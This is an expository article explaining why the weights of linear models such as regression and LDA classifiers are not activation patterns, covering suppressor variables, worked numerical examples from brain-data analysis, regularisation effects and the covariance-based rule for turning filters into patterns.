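# Interpreting the weight vectors of linear models: why coefficients are not activation patterns

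## Linear models and the two questions asked of their weights

A linear model estimates a quantity by multiplying each of several inputs by a fixed number, called a weight or coefficient, and adding up the products. Researchers use linear models to predict, for example, the temperature at which a material loses its electrical resistance or which picture a person is looking at. After fitting a model, people often inspect its weights to learn how the inputs relate to the quantity. They assume that the farther a weight is from zero, the more its input has to do with the quantity. This can be wrong when the inputs vary together, because an input that on its own carries no information about the quantity may get a weight as large as any other.

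With n inputs, x₁ to xₙ, the model is

ŝ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where s is the true value of the quantity and the hat on ŝ marks an estimate of it. If we stack the inputs in one column x and the weights in another column w, the same sum shrinks to ŝ = wᵀx. The raised T, for "transpose", lays the column w on its side so that each weight meets its own input. With w = (2, −1) and x = (3, 4), for instance, ŝ = 2·3 − 1·4 = 2. Many models also add a constant b, which shifts every estimate by the same amount and has no bearing on what follows.

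A linear classifier chooses between two labels by computing wᵀx + b and returning one label if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, give the example of a classifier that uses measurements of a person's brain activity to predict whether the person saw a picture of a cat or a dog. To fit the classifier, a researcher chooses the weights that give the best accuracy on examples with known answers, then tests them on new ones.

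### Why the weights look easy to read

Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, trace the good reputation of linear models to their additive structure. Each input has exactly one weight, and once all inputs are on a common scale, the weights seem to rank them. One of their datasets makes the attraction plain. It covers 21,263 superconducting materials, each with 81 features that come from its chemical composition, and the task is to predict the temperature below which the material's resistance vanishes. A physicist would love to run an eye down the 81 weights and learn which properties of the elements matter. (Strong correlations among the features, they go on to show, can make that impossible.)

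Surveys of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people, repeat this reputation. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists linear models among the "white box" models, which are interpretable by design, and describes their weights as the relative strength of each feature. It concedes, however, that in most practical settings even simple linear models take extra work to interpret. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) describe the usual practice as calling a feature important when its weight differs clearly from zero.

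If x₁ rises by one unit and the other inputs stay fixed, ŝ changes by exactly w₁. This holds for every linear model, but it is a fact about the model's output, and it doesn't establish that x₁ is related to the quantity being estimated. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) call this inference a widespread misconception. Their paper, printed in *NeuroImage* in February 2014, concerns brain data, where the misconception is that sensors or brain regions with large weights are strongly related to the task under study.

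Someone who asks what the weights mean may want to know how to combine the inputs to recover s, or in which inputs s is present, how strongly, and with what sign. The weights are the answer to the first question, but they need not be the answer to the second. To see why, we need a way to measure how quantities vary together.

### Variance, covariance and correlation

The variance of a quantity measures how much it spreads around its mean. It is the average squared distance of the observations from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, has the same units as the quantity.

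Covariance extends the idea to a pair. For each observation, multiply the first quantity's deviation from its mean by the second's, then average these products. If the two tend to rise and fall together the covariance is positive; if one tends to fall as the other rises, it is negative. Its size depends on the units, so a height in centimetres has a hundred times the covariance with weight that the same height has in metres. Correlation removes the units by dividing by both standard deviations:

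Corr(u, v) = Cov(u, v) / (Std(u) · Std(v))

Correlation always lies between −1 and 1. A correlation of zero rules out a straight-line relation between two quantities. Statistical independence is a stronger condition, meaning that knowing one quantity gives no information about the other.

For a model with many inputs, the covariance matrix Σ is a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the covariance of input i with input j. The diagonal holds each input's variance. When every entry off the diagonal is zero, the inputs are uncorrelated, which is rare in real data.

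### A signal, a distractor and two channels

Haufe and colleagues begin with the smallest case in which the two questions get different answers. Two sensors, or channels, record from the brain. The first picks up a signal of interest s, such as the presence or absence of an experimental condition, together with a strong distractor d, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up the distractor alone:

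x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

Subtracting the second channel from the first leaves s, so the best linear model has weights w = (1, −1) and estimates s exactly. For example, suppose s takes the values 1 and −1, d takes the values 3 and −3, and each of the four combinations occurs once.

| Moment | s | d | x₁ = s + d | x₂ = d | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
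| 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −1 |

The last column matches s every time. Alone, x₂ doesn't help to predict s, because it equals 3 once when s is 1 and once when s is −1, and its correlation with s is zero. The first channel contains s, but also the larger distractor d, so the correlation of x₁ with s is only about 0.32, and guessing s from the sign of x₁ would be right in two moments out of four. Perfect recovery is possible because of the relation between the channels, whose correlation is about 0.95. In the covariance matrix, the variances are 10 and 9, and the covariance between the channels is 9, all of it due to d.

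The weight on the second channel has to be −1, because no other pair of weights recovers s in all four moments. More data or a better algorithm wouldn't change it. Someone who read the sizes of the weights as evidence of signal would wrongly conclude that both channels carry s equally, when only one of them does. Haufe and colleagues point out that we can conclude from the two nonzero weights only that s is present in at least one of the channels.

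Statisticians use the term "suppressor variable" for an input like x₂, which has no association with the target but improves the prediction by helping to cancel a distractor in another input. Suppressors can also occur outside brain and sensor data. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) imagine a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model has to correct each reading for the patient's age, which gives age a nonzero weight. A doctor who took that weight at face value would start to think the disease was associated with age.

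### Filters and patterns, backward and forward models

The vector w is a filter. It contains the coefficients with which a linear model combines its inputs to estimate a quantity. The term comes from signal processing and fits because w is meant to let the signal through and keep the distractors out. The answer to the second question is the activation pattern, a, which has one entry per input giving the strength and sign with which s appears in that input. In the two-channel example, s enters x₁ with a factor of 1 and x₂ with a factor of 0, so the pattern is a = (1, 0), while the filter is w = (1, −1).

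Each vector belongs to its own kind of model. A backward model computes the quantity of interest from the data, as ŝ = wᵀx does. A forward model runs the other way and expresses the data as a function of the quantity plus noise:

x = a·s + ε

Here ε (epsilon) stands for everything in the data that s does not account for. In the example, ε is (d, d), the same distractor in both channels. A forward model follows the process that generates the data, in which brain activity produces the sensor readings, and a backward model estimates the activity from the readings. When s is something the researcher already knows, such as which picture was on the screen, neuroscientists also call the backward model decoding and the forward model encoding. The filter and the pattern have different units, so there is little reason to expect the same numbers in both. If s is in degrees and the inputs are in volts,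 the filter is in degrees per volt and the pattern is in volts per degree.

The weights and the activation pattern are sometimes the same. Suppose two neighbouring electrodes both pick up a signal s, each with its own independent noise, so that x₁ = s + n₁ and x₂ = s + n₂. Adding them, with weights (1, 1), gives 2s + n₁ + n₂. If the two noises are equally strong, the ratio of signal power to noise power is twice as high in this sum as in either electrode alone. The activation pattern is also (1, 1), so reading the weights as a map of the signal is correct in this case.

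Now change the first example slightly, as Haufe and colleagues do in their 2024 paper, so that the distractor enters the first channel with a minus sign: x₁ = s − d and x₂ = d. Adding the channels recovers s, so the weights are once more (1, 1). But the pattern is (1, 0). The same filter, down to the signs, goes with a signal in both channels in one case and in only one channel in the other. No inspection of w by itself, however careful, could tell these cases apart; one has to know how the inputs vary together. (Given the covariance matrix of the inputs, a short formula converts any filter into its pattern.)

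Forward models can also be misread. With a single quantity s, each entry of a describes one input and does not depend on the others. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn that this no longer holds when an encoding model predicts a brain response from many stimulus properties at once. The weight on each property then depends on which other properties are in the model, unless they are all uncorrelated, and a map of those weights is as hard to interpret as a map of a decoder's weights.

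### Where the distinction comes from

People who analyse electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of voltages from electrodes on the scalp, had practical reasons to distinguish the two vectors. Electrical potentials add, so every electrode records a weighted mixture of many brain sources, along with muscle activity and eye movements. Analysts combine the electrode signals to recover one source, but they need to know how strongly that source reaches each electrode to work out where it is.

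Parra, Alvino and colleagues (2002), in *Linear Spatial Integration for Single-Trial Detection in Encephalography*, already computed both. In one of their experiments, four people pressed a button with the left or right hand while 122 sensors recorded the magnetic field of the brain. A linear classifier that used the readings from just before the press predicted the hand correctly 79% of the time on average. For their map, they calculated how strongly the classifier's output was coupled to each sensor, rather than using the classifier's weights. They called the result a "sensor projection", which is an activation pattern. For one participant, it indicated a source in the part of the sensory-motor cortex that corresponds to the left hand. They valued this as a check on whether a classifier was picking up brain activity from the task itself or something that accompanied it, such as eye movements.

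Parra and other colleagues published the two-channel subtraction three years later, in *Recipes for the linear analysis of EEG* (2005), next to the case of two electrodes that share a signal. They used the subtraction to show what a linear combination can do. In the tutorial *Single-Trial Analysis and Classification of ERP Components* (preprint 2010), Blankertz, Lemm and colleagues used the same idea to caution readers about interpreting classifiers. They simulated two informative electrodes and got a classification error of 15%. When they let a rhythm from the back of the head leak into both, the error rose to 37%. Adding a third electrode at the back of the head, which recorded the rhythm, brought the error down to 16%. To perform this well, the classifier must give weight to the third electrode, even though that electrode cannot distinguish the classes by itself.

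So the distinction predates 2013, and Haufe and colleagues cite five earlier works that they build on, including the 2005 recipes and the tutorial. Their own contribution was to describe the misreading as a general problem for all linear backward models and to give a general method for deriving patterns from filters. They also explained who needs filters and who needs patterns by contrasting two users of brain data.

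A person who cannot move or speak can communicate through a brain-computer interface, a device that turns brain activity into commands. The tutorial by Blankertz and colleagues describes one, a typewriter on which groups of letters light up in turn while the user attends to the group that contains the right letter. The classifier has to tell the brain's response to that group from its response to the others. An electrode that helps only by cancelling noise is still useful, because the user wants the right letter and doesn't need to know where the signal came from. A filter is therefore the right tool for this purpose, and it doesn't need to be interpreted.

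The other is a surgeon who has to decide where to remove brain tissue. Haufe and colleagues put the surgeon's question as "Where can a surgeon cut, without damaging a certain brain function?" Answering it requires a pattern, because the surgeon needs to know where the function is. The classifier's weights could mislead the surgeon, since a region with a large weight may play no part in the function, and a region that does play a part may have a small weight. In the two-channel example, a surgeon relying on the weights would judge the site that picks up only the heartbeat to be as important as the site that carries the signal.

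## Why correlated inputs pull weights away from the signal

In the two-channel example we could find the weights by inspection. With real data a computer has to find them, usually by least squares, which minimizes the average squared error of the estimates. Least squares has an exact solution, which shows how correlations between inputs affect the weights.

### The least-squares weights

Let y be the known value the model has to reproduce, such as the label of each example. Subtracting the mean from y and from every input removes the constant b and shortens the algebra. The task is then to find the w that minimises the average of (y − wᵀx)².

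At the minimum, the derivative of this average with respect to each weight is zero. Working out the derivatives gives one condition per input: the error y − wᵀx must have zero covariance with that input. If the error still tended to rise with some input, a larger weight on that input would reduce it. Together the conditions read

Σw = Cov[x, y]

where Cov[x, y] is the column of covariances between each input and the target. Multiplying both sides by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, gives the weights:

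w = Σ⁻¹ Cov[x, y]

The column Cov[x, y] looks at the inputs one at a time, and an input unrelated to the target has a zero in it. The matrix Σ⁻¹ then mixes the entries. If the inputs are uncorrelated there is nothing to mix, and each weight is simply the input's covariance with y divided by the input's variance. Otherwise each weight also depends on how the other inputs relate to the target. For two inputs with variances v₁ and v₂, covariance c, and covariances k₁ and k₂ with the target, the formula becomes

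w₁ = (v₂k₁ − ck₂) / (v₁v₂ − c²)
w₂ = (v₁k₂ − ck₁) / (v₁v₂ − c²)

Suppose x₂ is uncorrelated with the target, so k₂ = 0. Its weight is still −ck₁ / (v₁v₂ − c²), which is zero only if the two inputs are uncorrelated (c = 0) or x₁ is also uncorrelated with the target (k₁ = 0). In the two-channel example, v₁ = 10, v₂ = 9, c = 9, k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0, so the weights are 1 and −1.

### Weights that separate two classes

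Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classifier that goes back to a 1936 paper by Ronald Fisher, leads to almost the same expression. It treats the examples of each class as a cloud of points in the space of inputs. The two clouds have different centres, μ₊ and μ₋, but the same shape, which the covariance matrix Σ within each class describes. If the clouds are Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction), we can write down how likely a data vector x is under each class and take the logarithm of the ratio. The terms that are quadratic in x are the same for both classes and cancel. What remains is a weighted sum of the inputs with weights

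w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The scale doesn't matter because doubling all the weights and the threshold leaves every decision unchanged. The vector μ₊ − μ₋ is the mean difference, Δμ. With the right threshold, no classifier of any kind makes fewer errors on such data than LDA. Haufe and colleagues point out that LDA is a special case of least squares. When y encodes the class, Cov[x, y] is proportional to Δμ, and the two methods give weights in the same direction.

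The LDA weights also maximise the ratio

(wᵀΔμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

The numerator is the squared gap between the average outputs for the two classes, and the denominator is the variance of the output within a class. A filter must therefore both amplify the signal and suppress everything else. For a filter of fixed length, the numerator is largest when w points along Δμ, which is the activation pattern of the class label. The denominator is small when w is close to perpendicular to the strongest noise. Unless the noise along Δμ is uncorrelated with the noise in perpendicular directions, the w that maximises the ratio points in a different direction from Δμ, giving up some signal to reduce the noise. Haufe and colleagues conclude that one cannot tell from a channel's weight how much of it amplifies the signal and how much suppresses noise.

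### A channel without signal that gets twice the weight

Haufe and colleagues constructed a Gaussian example to show how far the compromise can go. The class centres are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the mean difference is (3, 0) and only x₁ differs between the classes. Within each class, x₁ has variance 1.02, x₂ has variance 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30:

Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

To invert a matrix of this size, swap the two diagonal entries, change the sign of the other two, and divide everything by the determinant, which here is 1.02 · 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063. Multiplying the result by the mean difference gives

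w ∝ Σ⁻¹(3, 0) = (3 / 0.063) · (0.15, 0.30) ≈ (7.1, 14.3) ∝ (1, 2)

So x₂ gets twice the weight of x₁, even though its distribution is identical in the two classes. The factor is two because, within a class, x₁ falls by 2 on average for each unit that x₂ rises (−0.30 / 0.15 = −2). Adding 2x₂ to x₁ cancels the part of the noise in x₁ that is predictable from x₂. This reduces the variance within a class from 1.02 to 0.42 but leaves the gap between the class means at 3, since x₂ has the same mean in both.

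In the sample that Haufe and colleagues drew, the correlation with the class label was 0.83 for x₁ alone, 0.04 for x₂ alone (the true value is zero) and 0.92 for the combination. With equally common classes and a threshold at zero, a classifier that uses x₁ alone would be wrong about 7% of the time, and one that uses x₁ + 2x₂ about 1% of the time. The large weight on x₂ earns its place. (The conversion that the next section derives turns these weights back into a pattern proportional to (1, 0).)

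The noise in this example is strongest along the direction (1, −0.31), with variance 1.11, and weakest along the perpendicular direction (0.31, 1), with variance 0.057. The mean difference is about 17 degrees from the high-noise direction. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides the mean difference's component along each direction by the noise variance in that direction. The component along the low-noise direction is the smaller of the two before the division, but about six times as large as the other afterward. The resulting filter is about 81 degrees from the high-noise direction.

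Whenever only x₁ carries the signal, the ratio of the weights is

w₂ / w₁ = −ρ · σ₁ / σ₂

where ρ is the correlation between the noise in the two inputs, and σ₁ and σ₂ are its standard deviations. Haufe and colleagues give an equivalent formula in their 2024 paper and note that the weight on the uninformative input can be arbitrarily high relative to the other. It is enough for x₂ to record the distractor on a small scale, since the model then has to multiply it by a large number to match the distractor in x₁. The sign can go either way. It is negative when the noise rises and falls together in both inputs, and positive, as in the Gaussian example, when one tends to fall as the other rises.

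Correlated inputs can also come from the same sensor at different times. Haufe and colleagues consider a classifier that distinguishes brain activity evoked by a stimulus from activity at rest, using measurements from before and after the stimulus. Because activity drifts, the change between the two measurements is more informative than the later one alone, and the classifier may put large weights on both. Someone who read those weights as a map of the signal would conclude that the brain responded to the stimulus before it appeared.

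### Informative inputs with zero or reversed weights

An input that does carry the signal can meanwhile look irrelevant. Take two inputs whose noise has variance 1, and let the mean difference be (1, 0.5), so that both inputs are higher on average in the positive class and the difference in x₂ is half as large as in x₁. If ρ is again the correlation of the noise, the formula gives

w ∝ (1 − 0.5ρ, 0.5 − ρ)

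The table shows the weights for several values of ρ, scaled so that the weight on x₁ is always 1. The last column is the ratio that LDA maximises, the squared gap between the classes divided by the variance within a class. For x₁ alone, this ratio would be 1.

| Noise correlation ρ | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Separation of the classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 2.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
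| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1 | −0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 1 | −0.86 | 3.08 |

The mean difference is (1, 0.5) in every row. The weights match it only when the noise is uncorrelated.

At ρ = 0.5, x₂ gets zero weight, although it would classify better than chance by itself. This is because x₂ then equals half of x₁ plus independent noise, so it contains only a noisier version of the class information in x₁. A surgeon who used this classifier's weights as a map would conclude that the site of x₂ is safe to cut.

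At ρ = 0.8 the inputs share so much noise that x₂ is more useful for measuring the noise than the signal. Subtracting half of x₂ from x₁ shrinks the gap between the classes by a quarter but removes more than half of the variance. The weight on x₂ is therefore negative, even though x₂ is higher in the positive class, and the separation is exactly as good as it was with uncorrelated noise and a weight of +0.5. Haufe and colleagues state more generally that, depending on the noise, one can construct filters with zero weights at most of the relevant channels, or with large weights of the wrong sign.

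### Suppressor variables since 1939

Statisticians and psychologists knew about such weights long before anyone used them to map the brain. *Suppressor Variables in Social Work Research* (Pandey and Elliott, 2010) traces the idea to Horst Mendershausen, who in 1939 described "clearing variates", which have no connection to the outcome but help to determine it through their connection with other predictors. Two years later Paul Horst divided predictors into prediction variables, which correlate appreciably with the outcome, and suppression variables, which hardly correlate with it but do correlate with the other predictors. He expected suppression variables to usually get negative weights. This holds when a suppressor correlates positively with the predictor it corrects, but x₂ in the Gaussian example is a suppressor with a positive weight.

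*The Causal Structure of Suppressor Variables* (Kim, 2019) retells Horst's own example, which comes from pilot selection. Verbal ability had almost no correlation with navigation skill, but adding it to a model that already used technical ability substantially improved the predictions. Verbal ability got a negative weight. A common interpretation is that a test of technical ability also partly measures verbal ability, and the negative weight removes that part. Reading the weight as a fact about pilots would wrongly suggest that those with lower verbal ability navigate better.

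Later authors widened the term, and a variable can now be a suppressor under one definition but not another. *Graphical Views of Suppression and Multicollinearity in Multiple Linear Regression* (Friedman and Wall, 2005) contrasts two definitions. Horst's suppressor has no correlation with the outcome, correlates with the other predictor, and increases the variance that the model explains. Richard Darlington's, from 1968, gets a negative weight although no predictor has a negative correlation with the outcome. In the Gaussian example above, x₂ meets Horst's definition but not Darlington's, because its weight is positive. In the table above, at ρ = 0.8, x₂ meets Darlington's definition but not Horst's, because it is associated with the class.

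In 1974, Anthony Conger proposed defining a suppressor by its effect on the other variables. According to Pandey and Elliott, his definition includes any variable that increases the regression weight of another predictor when added to the model. This covers both of the cases just mentioned. It also covers what Conger named reciprocal suppression, in which two predictors correlate positively with the outcome but negatively with each other, and each increases the other's weight. Both predictors are informative, unlike Mendershausen's clearing variates, and neither has a surprising sign.

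Friedman and Wall brought some order to this by holding the two correlations with the outcome fixed and varying the correlation between the predictors. Nazifi and Fadishei (2022), in *Supsim*, set out the result. Let r₁ and r₂ be the correlations of the predictors with the outcome, both positive and with r₁ the larger, and let r₁₂ be the correlation between the predictors. Once all variables have variance 1, the weights are

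β₁ = (r₁ − r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)
β₂ = (r₂ − r₁r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

If r₁₂ is negative, both weights are positive and the predictors together explain more of the variance than the sum of what each explains alone, which Friedman and Wall call enhancement. For positive values of r₁₂ up to r₂/r₁, the predictors are partly redundant. The weight β₂ is zero at r₂/r₁ and negative beyond it. When r₁₂ is larger still, enhancement occurs again, but the weights now have opposite signs.

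In a worked example from Statistical Horizons' *When do suppressor effects occur*, two predictors have correlations of 0.40 and 0.20 with the outcome and 0.60 with each other. The correlation between the predictors is just past the point where the second weight turns negative, so the weights are about 0.44 and −0.06 even though all three correlations are positive. Whether this is suppression again depends on the definition. It would count under Darlington's and Conger's definitions, but not under one that requires the predictors to explain more variance together than the sum of what each explains separately. Together they explain 16%, and separately they explain 16% and 4%.

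Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, note that some published definitions of suppressors contradict each other and that others make sense only for linear models. They define suppressors by their position in a causal diagram. Horst's case is the clearest for understanding how to read weights, because the input contains no signal and any nonzero weight would misleadingly suggest that it does.

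In real data, a predictor can be almost uncorrelated with the target and still improve a regression. Pandey and Elliott describe a 2003 study by Walker that predicted the salaries of administrators at educational institutions. At private institutions, the correlation between an administrator's level of education and salary was only 0.014, but education had a statistically significant negative coefficient in the regression, and including it raised the share of variance explained from 22% to 36%. At public institutions, the correlation was 0.010 and the gain was smaller, from 26% to 28%. The raw correlation does not support reading the negative coefficient as evidence that education goes with lower pay. Walker traced the effect to education's correlation with other predictors, including age.

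Pandey and Elliott point out that researchers often drop every variable that has no significant correlation with the outcome before they fit a model. This removes the suppressors, which would have made the predictions more accurate.

### Suppression, unstable weights and units

People often confuse suppression with two other reasons to distrust weights, and each has a different remedy. One is that weights depend on the units of the inputs. Suppose that, for the imagined disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age, normal pressure rises by 0.5 mmHg (millimetres of mercury) with each year of age and the disease adds 20 mmHg. A good model then subtracts 0.5 times age from pressure, so its weights on pressure and age are proportional to 1 and −0.5. If we record age in decades instead of years, the same model has weights proportional to 1 and −5, and age seems ten times as important.

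The standard remedy is to multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its input, which gives standardised coefficients that don't depend on units. Suppose that half of the patients have the disease, that their ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, and that nothing else affects pressure. The standard deviation of pressure is then 12.5 mmHg, and the standardised weights are proportional to 12.5 and −7.5, or 1 and −0.6, whether we measure age in years or decades. Age still has a weight more than half as large as that of blood pressure, despite having no association with the disease. The 0.6 is the correlation between age and blood pressure, because β₂ equals −r₁₂β₁ when r₂ is zero. With two inputs, standardising keeps a pure suppressor's weight smaller in magnitude than that of the input it corrects, but the weight reaches zero only when the inputs are uncorrelated and there is no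 suppression.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) give a similar example in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. A disease is equally common in both sexes, but the normal level of its marker differs between them, so sex gets a weight for the same reason as age.

Correlated inputs also make the weights unstable. When two inputs are nearly collinear, meaning that one is almost a multiple of the other, the data barely constrain how the weight is divided between them. Two almost identical sensors that both record the signal might get weights of 0.5 and 0.5 in one sample and 5 and −4 in the next, with almost the same predictions. The variance of an estimated weight in a two-input model contains the factor 1 / (1 − r₁₂²), where r₁₂ is the correlation between the inputs. At a correlation of 0.99, this factor is about 50, so the weight's typical error is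 about seven times as large as with uncorrelated inputs.

Suppression can occur even when inputs are only moderately correlated. In the Gaussian example, the correlation between the inputs over both classes together is −0.43, which inflates the variance of the weights by only about a fifth. Two near-duplicate sensors can also have unstable weights without either being a suppressor. But suppression and unstable weights can occur together. Nazifi and Fadishei simulated a dataset with two predictors whose correlations were only 0.07 and 0.065 with the outcome, but −0.981 with each other. Either predictor alone would explain less than half a percent of the variance; together they explained 49%, each with a standardised weight of about 3.6.

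The statistician Ronald Christensen doubts that we should trust such a fit. In *Comment by Christensen and Reply*, a response to Friedman and Wall, he uses an example that we can reduce to three observations. Let x₁ be (1, 0.01, 0), x₂ be (1, 0, 0) and the target be (0, 1, 0). Then 100x₁ − 100x₂ reproduces the target perfectly. But if an error of 0.01 in the last value changes x₁ to (1, 0.01, 0.01), the best model accounts for only half of the target's squared length. The fit depended entirely on the small difference between the inputs, so a measurement error of the same size was enough to spoil it. Christensen sees no way to find out whether a fit of this kind is real except to collect more data.

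### Why more data does not help

More data reduces instability because the random error of an estimated weight shrinks as the sample grows, but it doesn't remove suppression. The formula w = Σ⁻¹Cov[x, y] applies to the true covariances as well as to their estimates, so even the best possible linear model gives a suppressor a nonzero weight. As the sample grows, the estimated weights converge to these misleading values.

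In the Gaussian example, a larger sample would bring the measured correlation between x₂ and the label down from 0.04 towards zero, and the ratio of the weights would settle at 2. With 100 observations, the least-squares weight on x₂ is already about ten standard errors from zero by the usual formula, and with 400 it would be about twenty. A significance test on a weight tests whether the input helps the model when the other inputs are already in it. x₂ does help, and a larger sample would strengthen the evidence for that.

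### Why penalties and sparse weights do not help either

When data are scarce, analysts usually regularise the model by adding a penalty for large weights to the squared error. Ridge regression uses an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and the lasso uses an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of their absolute values. L2 penalties shrink all the weights and make them more stable when inputs are nearly collinear. L1 penalties also set some weights to exactly zero, which leaves a short list of inputs that readers may take to be the ones that matter.

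The ridge weights have a formula of their own:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Cov[x, y]

Here λ is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. The penalty has the same effect as adding independent noise to each input. In the Gaussian example, the ratio of the weight on x₂ to the weight on x₁ becomes 0.30 / (0.15 + λ), which is 2 without a penalty. At λ = 0.15 the weights are equal, and the correlation of the output with the label falls from 0.92 to 0.89. Reducing the weight on x₂ to a tenth of that on x₁ takes λ = 2.85, which lowers the correlation to 0.84, barely above the 0.83 that x₁ achieves alone. So a strong enough L2 penalty pushes the weights towards the pattern here, but only by removing most of the noise cancellation that made the model useful. An analyst who chooses λ for accuracy will choose a much smaller value.

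An L1 penalty can drop an informative input and keep a suppressor. In the heartbeat example, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s has variance 1 and d has variance 9. We now add a third channel, x₃ = 0.4s + e, which contains a weaker copy of the signal plus independent noise e. If we minimise half the average squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights, the solution is approximately (0.80, −0.79, 0). This solution keeps x₂, which records only the heartbeat, and drops x₃, which records the signal. The penalty may well remove the suppressor in other data, but this is not guaranteed, because the penalty depends only on the size of the weights and not on whether each input is related to the target.

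The signal can also be present in more inputs than the filter uses, or in fewer. In the table above, the filter at ρ = 0.5 uses only x₁, although the signal is in both inputs. In the Gaussian example, the filter uses both inputs, although the signal is only in x₁. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about brain data. A researcher who believes that only a few regions respond to a task may choose an L1 penalty to express that belief, but the penalty applies to the filter, not to the activation pattern. Its effect on the pattern depends on the covariance matrix and is hard to work out.

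Regularisation is still useful. Haufe and colleagues call it indispensable when data are scarce, because a model that estimates the signal better also leads to a better estimate of its pattern, whatever the weights look like. In 2024, Haufe and colleagues also acknowledged that a sparse model leaves fewer inputs to investigate, though each remaining input may still be a suppressor. A researcher who wants to assume that the signal is present in only a few places can apply the penalty to the pattern, but first needs a way to compute the pattern from the weights.

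## Turning weights into activation patterns

Multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix of the inputs gives its activation pattern. Haufe and colleagues derived this rule from a single requirement on the forward model and proved that only one pattern meets it. The rule works for any linear model, regardless of how the weights were obtained.

### The rule for one output

Suppose we have a filter w and have computed its output ŝ = wᵀx for every example. As before, we subtract the means, so that the inputs and the output all average zero. We now look for a forward model that expresses the inputs through this output:

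x = a·ŝ + ε

This equation alone doesn't determine a, because any choice of a satisfies it if ε is whatever a·ŝ leaves over. Haufe and colleagues therefore require ε to be uncorrelated with ŝ, since any part of the noise that varied with the output would belong in a·ŝ.

Now multiply both sides by ŝ and average over the examples. The left side becomes Cov[x, ŝ], the column of covariances between each input and the output. On the right, the first term becomes a times the variance of ŝ, and the second vanishes because of the requirement. So

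a = Cov[x, ŝ] / Var[ŝ]

Since ŝ is itself wᵀx, the covariance on top equals Σₓw, where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the inputs over all examples. This gives the rule

a = Σₓw / Var[ŝ]

The variance is a single number and affects only the length of a, so people often write a ∝ Σₓw.

A weight w_j is the change in the output when input j rises by one unit and the other inputs stay fixed. A pattern entry a_j is the average change in input j that goes with a rise of one unit in the output, while the other inputs vary as they do in the data.

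In the heartbeat example, the covariance matrix was [10, 9; 9, 9] and the filter was (1, −1). Their product is (10 − 9, 9 − 9) = (1, 0). Dividing by the output variance, which is 1, gives the correct pattern, (1, 0).

### How the uninformative input drops out

The Gaussian example, where the uninformative input gets twice the weight of the informative one, takes one more step. The covariance matrix we used there described the spread within each class, and Σₓ has to describe all the examples together. The class means of x₁ lie 1.5 on either side of zero, which adds 1.5² = 2.25 to its variance. Nothing else changes, because x₂ has the same mean in both classes. Multiplying by the filter (1, 2) gives

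[3.27, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15] · (1, 2) = (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0)

The variance of the output is also 2.67, so the pattern is exactly (1, 0). The second entry is zero because x₂'s negative correlation with x₁ cancels its direct contribution to the output, which has a weight of 2.

The noise term of this forward model is ε = x − a·ŝ = (−2x₂, x₂). Applying the filter to it gives −2x₂ + 2x₂ = 0. The filter removes this noise, which it could not do without a weight on x₂.

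The cancellation doesn't depend on the numbers. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked through the same kind of two-class problem with the noise left general. With weights of 1 and −ρ·σ₁/σ₂, the ratio from the previous section, the covariance of x₂ with the output is

ρ·σ₁·σ₂ − (ρ·σ₁/σ₂)·σ₂² = 0

whatever the correlation ρ and the standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ of the noise.

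### Several outputs at once

Some methods extract several quantities from the same data. One is independent component analysis (ICA), which separates a mixed recording into sources that are as statistically independent as possible. Let W be the matrix whose K columns are the filters, so that ŝ = Wᵀx is now a column of K outputs, which Haufe and colleagues call factors. The forward model is x = Aŝ + ε, where each column of A is the pattern of one factor. We again require the noise to be uncorrelated with every factor, and we assume that no factor is a weighted sum of the others, so that their covariance matrix Σ_ŝ has an inverse. Then the theorem states that

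A = Σₓ W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

and that no other A meets the requirement.

To prove it, substitute the forward model into the backward model:

ŝ = Wᵀx = WᵀAŝ + Wᵀε

Multiply from the right by ŝᵀ and average. The noise term vanishes, leaving Σ_ŝ = WᵀAΣ_ŝ, and multiplying by Σ_ŝ⁻¹ gives

WᵀA = I

Each filter therefore passes its own pattern with a gain of exactly 1 and cancels the patterns of all the other factors. Substituting this into the previous equation gives Wᵀε = 0, so the filters also cancel the noise term. The factors ŝ can still be noisy, because ε contains only the disturbances that the filters removed. Any that they failed to remove are part of ŝ.

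Multiplying x = Aŝ + ε from the right by ŝᵀ and averaging gives ΣₓW = AΣ_ŝ, because εŝᵀ is required to average to zero. Therefore A = ΣₓWΣ_ŝ⁻¹. This A meets the requirement, since with ε defined as x − Aŝ, the average of εŝᵀ is ΣₓW − ΣₓWΣ_ŝ⁻¹Σ_ŝ, which is zero.

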